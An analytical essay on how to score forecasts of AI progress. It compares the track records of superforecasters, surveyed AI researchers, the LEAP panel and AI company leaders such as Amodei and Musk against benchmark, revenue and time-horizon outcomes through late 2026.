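People want to know how a forecast for 2030 is faring long before 2030, but a scorecard that counts only settled claims will favour optimists. "AGI by 2030" could be proved right next year but can't be proved wrong until the deadline, and the reverse is true of "No AGI before 2030". The optimists' successes and the sceptics' failures are therefore counted first. A scorecard can avoid this bias by counting a claim only once its deadline has passed, even if the answer was obvious earlier.

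Metaculus faces a version of this problem because it averages each person's score over every day a question is open. Its example is a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can close early only if the answer is yes. If the average stopped at the landing, people could raise their scores by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the remaining days as 0 and including them in the average.

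Early grading also tempts graders to judge close cases by the spirit of a prediction rather than its wording. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviewed ten predictions for 2026 with more than four months of the year left. One gave about a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough. Cotra called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The forecast's Brier score would be 0.64 if the result were graded yes and 0.04 if it were graded no, so this one decision changes the average for all ten by 0.06. Graders should score by the wording and note separately whether the prediction was met in spirit.

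When a forecast describes a path instead of a single event, graders often report progress as a fraction of the predicted pace. Suppose someone predicts that the longest software task AI can complete will grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, doubling every six months. After one year the prediction is 4 hours, but AI manages only 2. The length has doubled once instead of twice, so the pace is 50%. If that pace continues, AI will reach 16 hours after four years instead of two.

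The fraction depends on the unit. AI has gained one hour instead of three, so its pace measured in hours is 33%. Counting doublings makes more sense for something that grows exponentially, but the grader has to say which method they used.

The fraction also depends on the starting point. If better measurements show that AI could manage only half an hour at the start, that time has doubled twice and the predicted *rate* was exactly right, although AI is still behind the predicted level. A revised starting point also affected the result when the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. One of the graders said in a reply to Second Thoughts that a strikingly low figure of 17% came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the start.

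The way several paces are averaged can make a big difference to the overall figure. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of 58% to 66% when it averages by category, but 75% or 84% when it averages the 15 individual predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The project reasonably prefers the lower figures because it doesn't want one topic to dominate. The later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) dropped some old predictions, so its results aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones.

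When progress runs at 60% of the predicted pace, the delay depends on how far ahead the forecast looked. A milestone predicted for one year ahead would arrive eight months late, and one predicted for ten years ahead would arrive almost seven years late. The 60% figure also doesn't show whether the forecaster was overconfident, because that depends on how probable the forecaster said the predicted path was.

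### Letter grades and half credit

Simple grades lose even more information. Readers of *How did Leopold do*, a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argued about its rating of 3.5 for the essay's revenue forecast. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure available before April was $60 billion. One reader thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad with months to go, and the reviewer agreed that 3.5 was a bit harsh. If revenue was tripling every year, it would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in less than six months. Reporting both figures, and that the comparison was made three months early, is more informative than any grade.

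Some scorecards also give half credit. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. For the 2025 predictions the gap is much wider, 20% against 45%, because five of the ten were partial. A forecast can be partial because the predicted event happened on a different scale, a different company was responsible or a threshold was nearly reached. Naming the wrong company may matter less to a reader following the trend than to an investor who bought that company's shares.

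Neither percentage measures calibration, because the forecasts came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that each seemed 20% likely, but terrible for events the writers thought 90% certain. The State of AI Report points out that most of its predictions were unlikely, and that anyone could get a better score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

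## How accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

Several groups of experts and skilled forecasters have made numerical forecasts of AI milestones whose target dates have since passed. The State of AI Report has not made forecasts of this kind. The groups mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but they expected too much change in some other areas, including clean energy and public worry about AI.

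### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores that September. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four results about AI. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, in July 2025.

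| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' average log score is 2.6 and the experts' is 1.6, where lower is better. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results makes the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This exaggerates the experts' advantage because it treats the results as independent, when better language models were behind all four. If the questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provided only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions.

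Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The climate questions may help explain the tie. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

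Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but was not enough to beat the trend formula.

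The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the risks they saw by 2100, including the risk from AI. So the superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI test results doesn't show that they were wrong to see less danger. Short-run skill may have nothing to do with judging such risks, or 38 questions, many about things nearly everyone thought unlikely, may be too few to measure skill well enough for a link to appear.

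More XPT questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

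| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the revisions suggest that AI progress between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts surprised researchers. The date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier by 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Researchers who had expected that much progress in 2022 would have had little reason to change their answers. The occupation date was less consistent, moving 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

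The large gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations appeared in every survey, so it wasn't a fluke of the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. One difference is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people asked about occupations first had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then do the same for a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate might well make full automation seem further away.

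A smaller change of wording also moved the answers by many years. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents for the years in which the chance of an AI milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the first group gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2040, and the second group gave even odds by 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that made the survey famous. The first wording gave earlier dates in all three surveys.

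The researchers also predicted when 39 narrower milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do the task within a year of deciding to. Some came earlier than predicted. The researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model without help by 2028 (fine-tuning means giving an existing model extra training). According to Epoch AI, AI was already scoring above the human expert baseline on a set of machine learning problems of this kind by the end of 2025.

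Forecasts about mathematics were off by much more. Researchers expected that AI would not prove publishable theorems or solve a Millennium Prize problem until after the mid-2030s. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

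Forecast dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that appeared in every survey moved later after 2016. Researchers in 2016 may have been too optimistic about some of these milestones, but the survey design could also have caused some of the shift. AI Impacts kept every old milestone on the list, even ones that AI had arguably reached, and respondents could only give future dates. A milestone that AI reached in 2021 would therefore have moved later in the 2022 survey, whatever anyone had predicted in 2016.

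### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast that year's AI progress. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were far from typical. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table shows their median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's analysis.

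| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
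| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. Two were almost exact and one was too high. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, AI beat the median forecast by an average of about 7 points, mainly because of Cybench, which tests hacking. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would draw unwelcome attention, and others hadn't looked at the trend.

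The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Roughly half the error (measured as a ratio) came from the $4.7 billion that respondents saw as the starting point, which included an old figure for OpenAI. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold instead. Many respondents who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple.

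The forecasters, however, overestimated how much public attention to technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by 50%.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The largest error was on weapons, where many respondents doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

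Fewer than half the respondents added 80% ranges. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, depending on the question, which is close to the intended 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. These figures are weaker evidence of good calibration than they appear, because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes. If the Cybench score had risen a little more, many ranges would have missed it.

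The 2025 benchmark results don't help to choose between earlier and later forecasts of human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that forecasters who were about right on benchmarks had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for it. But respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately, though the difference could be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a long way from human-level AI.

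AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions are about the whole year, so final grading has to wait until 2027.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP's experts have been forecasting since mid-2025, and few of their questions have come due. As of early December 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel. Anyone who checks LEAP's forecasts now can use only the questions whose answers are already known. Like other early grading, this makes the panel look too cautious.

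With that warning, the early results all show experts underestimating AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

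A commenter on that article noticed that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the problems that some AI could already solve. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the error was about three problems. The experts were still wrong by the rules of the question, but a test this small provides little evidence of how wrong they were.

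### METR's time horizon

A better test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR works it out in three steps:

1. It pays professionals to do a set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. (For some tasks it has to estimate the time.)
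2. It has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

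An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace someone for a working day. METR times people who are new to the task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and most jobs are messier.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour short of the other two.

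AI has almost certainly passed these forecasts too. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses other benchmark scores to estimate the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by September, nearly eight times the experts' forecast. METR didn't measure that horizon directly, and had warned by May that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

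The panelists also forecast when AI would reach an eight-hour 80% horizon. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the reconstruction is even roughly right, AI reached that horizon in 2026.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. That was close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes as a little less than two doublings a year. By 2026 the pace was probably faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would have taken the record from 1.5 hours in April to more than 6 by the end of the year. So the experts seem to have extrapolated a real but outdated trend.

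In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside researcher, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 26.7-hour horizon were too long by that factor, the correct figure would be 11.6 hours, still well above what LEAP's panelists expected for 2026.

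Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with two-minute ones, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this might have expected growth in the time horizon to slow once AI passed 30 minutes, but it did not.

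### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

About a year later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and the proof has been checked by computer. It shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, came out the same month.

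The experts' near-term forecasts were close to an extrapolation from past progress that ignores AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since 2000, a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Only the experts' 2040 forecast was clearly higher than the extrapolation. Many experts who gave low answers mentioned this base rate, while most of those who gave high answers either ignored it or said that AI had fundamentally changed the situation.

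The experts disagreed widely, so "60% by 2040" summarizes their views poorly. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were perhaps 18 months or less from solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and he was roughly right about the date, though another company solved it first. Those with low forecasts doubted that language models could develop the new concepts such a proof would need. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

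How badly the experts did depends partly on the resolution rule. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding a prize. Many respondents thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. If the question resolves only when the institute awards the prize, the earliest it could resolve "yes" is the autumn of 2028. The only award so far took over seven years, and a similar wait would last until late 2033.

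| Deadline | Experts' median | Brier score if a checked proof is enough | Brier score if no prize comes by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Some of the low forecasts were therefore about how slowly a committee works, not about AI. The rule that the result be "likely not producible without AI" matters less. It might have been hard to apply if a mathematician had only used a chatbot for advice, but it is much easier to apply to a proof that AI agents found themselves.

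Together with the Olympiad result and the time horizon, this surprise suggests that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI on problems whose answers can be checked, though on its own it can't show that 10% was the wrong answer.

### Why the errors change direction

Timing explains some of the pattern. AI scores often jump when a company releases a new kind of model, so forecasts made just before a jump are too low. XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. The AI Digest survey shows the same effect over a few weeks. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median from after it was about 10% too high.

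The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how much room a benchmark has left for improvement. SWE-bench Verified had the highest starting score of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, and it was the only one for which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents knew that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising, and they expected this one to finish near the maximum. Epoch AI isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

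The accuracy of a forecast probably depends most on the kind of question. AI companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A panel of forecasters could be far too cautious about mathematics but about right, or even too optimistic, about open-ended work.

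Naam makes a similar argument with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For real work at 80% success, OpenAI's central estimate of the time horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour horizon is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios are a little unfair because they compare the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. For the same models, the gap is 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Some of the remaining gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have done, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a forecast of a three-hour horizon for 2026 was much too low for METR's tasks and may have been much too high for ordinary work in an AI company.

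Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, so their errors don't all fit a pattern of underestimating what AI can do and overestimating its effects on the world. The hydrogen, carbon capture and public attention questions do fit, since all three needed factories to be built or millions of people to change their minds. But revenue also depends on people, as customers, and even a group of AI enthusiasts guessed half the true figure. The revenue forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. With carbon capture, forecasters expected very fast growth and got almost none. In both cases the direction of the error depended on whether the growth rate held up, which is hard to know in advance.

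The direction of forecast errors also depends on who is forecasting. The AI Digest respondents expected human-level AI by about 2030, and their median forecast was roughly right on benchmarks. XPT's superforecasters were much more doubtful about AI and did badly on similar questions. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have looked accurate and the AI Digest respondents would have looked biased toward expecting too much progress.

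## How accurate company leaders have been

The heads of AI companies usually expect faster progress than experts or superforecasters, both of whom underestimated AI's test scores. It is unclear whether the leaders are better guides, because their records are harder to check. They rarely give probabilities and often don't say what would count as success. For example, people still disagree about whether a forecast that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in 2025 came true.

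### Amodei's forecast about code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". People would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that companies could dismiss 90% of their programmers.

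Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own code, but the question was about jobs across the economy, so he may have meant everyone's. One commenter in *Dario Amodei*, an online discussion of the forecast, guessed that he meant "economically useful code". A member of LEAP's expert panel, quoted by Murphy and colleagues, thought the forecast covered all coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud".

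If Amodei meant all code, the forecast failed. Near the end of the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but these figures are so far below 90% that better data would probably lead to the same conclusion.

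Amodei defended the forecast about seven months later, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether AI was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes even the narrower claim. Its author, who had talked privately with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code, with the share near 90% on only a minority of teams. The company-wide share might have been near 90% if the count included all useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once and deletes. The author was less worried by the missed date than by Amodei's failure to admit the miss clearly.

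Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the 90% figure given by the company's leaders also counted scripts and experimental code. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus.

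| Reading of "the code" | AI's share in September or October 2025 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in finished products | 20–25% | No good measurement | Wrong, by an unknown amount |
| All code anyone generates | About 40% | Perhaps 90% by March 2026 | Wrong, perhaps by six months |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Wrong by roughly 8 to 12 months |
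| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | None needed | About right |

The March 2026 entry comes from Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). The blog's author had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that it was only too simple. AI was writing many programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people still type 100 lines and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced no human work.

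Merged code at Anthropic is the fairest test, because the company can measure it and Amodei cited Anthropic in defending his forecast. By that measure, AI took 14 to 18 months to reach 90% of merged code, two to three times as long as his outer limit. Redwood's author had expected 9 to 15 months, which was closer but may also have been too short. Still, a sceptic who guessed in March 2025 that it would take five years would have been much further off than Amodei.

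Redwood's author treats Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42 if only merged code counts, or 0.12 if scripts count too. The author also estimates that their own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did.

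The second half of Amodei's forecast is harder to score because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year. Some individuals had reached that point by then. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Anthropic as a whole had not, since AI's share of merged code was still only somewhere above 80% in May.

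In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He argued that engineers still have to set up systems, test features and write memos even when AI writes every line of code. Later figures support his argument. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when Claude was writing over 90% of the code, it "led" only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development.

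### Musk's self-driving dates

For more than a decade, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has been predicting when self-driving cars will arrive, and some of his predictions are among the most clearly wrong by any technology executive.

| When he spoke | What he expected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
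| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive more reliably than people | End of 2021 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population, if regulators agree | End of 2025 |

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in June 2025 with a few cars in part of Austin, Texas, each with an employee in the passenger seat. Even if that launch counts as the start of what Musk promised for 2020, it was about five years late and far short of a million cars. At the end of 2025, the service covered only parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

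All five errors are in the same direction, which is strong evidence of bias. In December 2015 Musk thought full autonomy was two years away. About five years later, in January 2021, he still thought it was up to a year away, so his expected wait had shrunk by about one year.

Wikipedia has a long list of Musk's predictions about self-driving Teslas, but a hit rate calculated from it would be misleading. Many of the entries repeat the same prediction with a new date, so they aren't independent. People are also more likely to compile such a list for someone already famous for missing deadlines. The list is good evidence of how reliable Musk's dates for Tesla are, but much weaker evidence about executives in general.

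It is weak evidence even about self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, within Musk's deadline for robotaxis. Applied to the whole industry, his forecast would have been right about when the technology would first work but wrong about how fast it would spread. Murphy and colleagues report that autonomous vehicles provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

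Musk has also missed a date for AI. In December 2024 he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That did not happen on any demanding definition. GPT-5, for example, still scored zero for storing long-term memories in autumn 2025. In the same post Musk gave a probability of "~100%" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, a forecast that will receive nearly the worst possible Brier score if it is wrong.

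### Other leaders' dated claims

Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote on X in June 2023 that language models' hallucinations (confident false statements) would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He was probably wrong, even allowing for the vagueness of "largely", since in September 2025 OpenAI still described hallucinations as a fundamental challenge for all language models.

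Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more accurate forecast in a June 2025 essay, writing that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 easily met that standard. Altman may even have been too cautious, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had found a new way to multiply certain matrices a month before the essay.

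Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said in March 2024 that AI would do well on every test people take within about five years, and suggested this as one way to define AGI. By September 2026, halfway to that deadline, he was saying that AGI had arrived. By his own later judgment, his forecast had been too cautious. For anyone who rejects that judgment, the forecast remains open until 2029.

Other claims are too vague to grade fairly. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that companies would "probably" have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". By the end of 2025, AI could write much of the code that such an engineer writes but couldn't do the whole job, so the grade depends on how one interprets "sort of".

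In a less noticed forecast, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had grown about tenfold in 2025, from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. A Europa Press headline puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 15 billion, which implies a yearly rate of about $60 billion, or more if the figure is in euros. If revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, the rate would have been only about $40 billion by the middle of that quarter. Amodei's guess therefore looks too low, though the year is not yet over.

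In February 2026 Cherny said that the job title "software engineer" could start to disappear that year, which is now almost over. The headline of *‘It's going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) goes further, suggesting that software engineers themselves "could go extinct this year". The stronger version is almost certain to be wrong, since Anthropic itself was still reporting its code output per engineer in November.

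The most important forecasts are still open. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, which meant between 2030 and 2035. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, which meant between late 2028 and late 2029. His new range is much narrower and falls entirely before the old one.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to Digg. He uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In 2011 he published an estimate centred on 2028, and unlike most leaders, he has hardly changed his forecast since. He is therefore probably not just reacting to the latest models, though the date could still be wrong. His 65% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI exists before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

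### The gap between LEAP and the lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues compare LEAP's forecasts with leaders' public statements. In their summary, the leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

| Leader | Date of statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2024 | AI exceeds all humans combined by 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI is broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
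| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "probably" arrives during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | AGI arrives in five to ten years |

The summary doesn't fit Hassabis, whose earliest date at the time was 2030, and it leaves out how uncertain some leaders were. Two months after the January statement, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields was two, three or "maybe four" years away, and that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. This implies a 20% to 30% chance that it won't exist by March 2029.

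The gap between the leaders' forecasts and LEAP's is still very large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives this century, or about 20% without that assumption. Amodei gave more than three times that probability to a similar achievement arriving a decade sooner.

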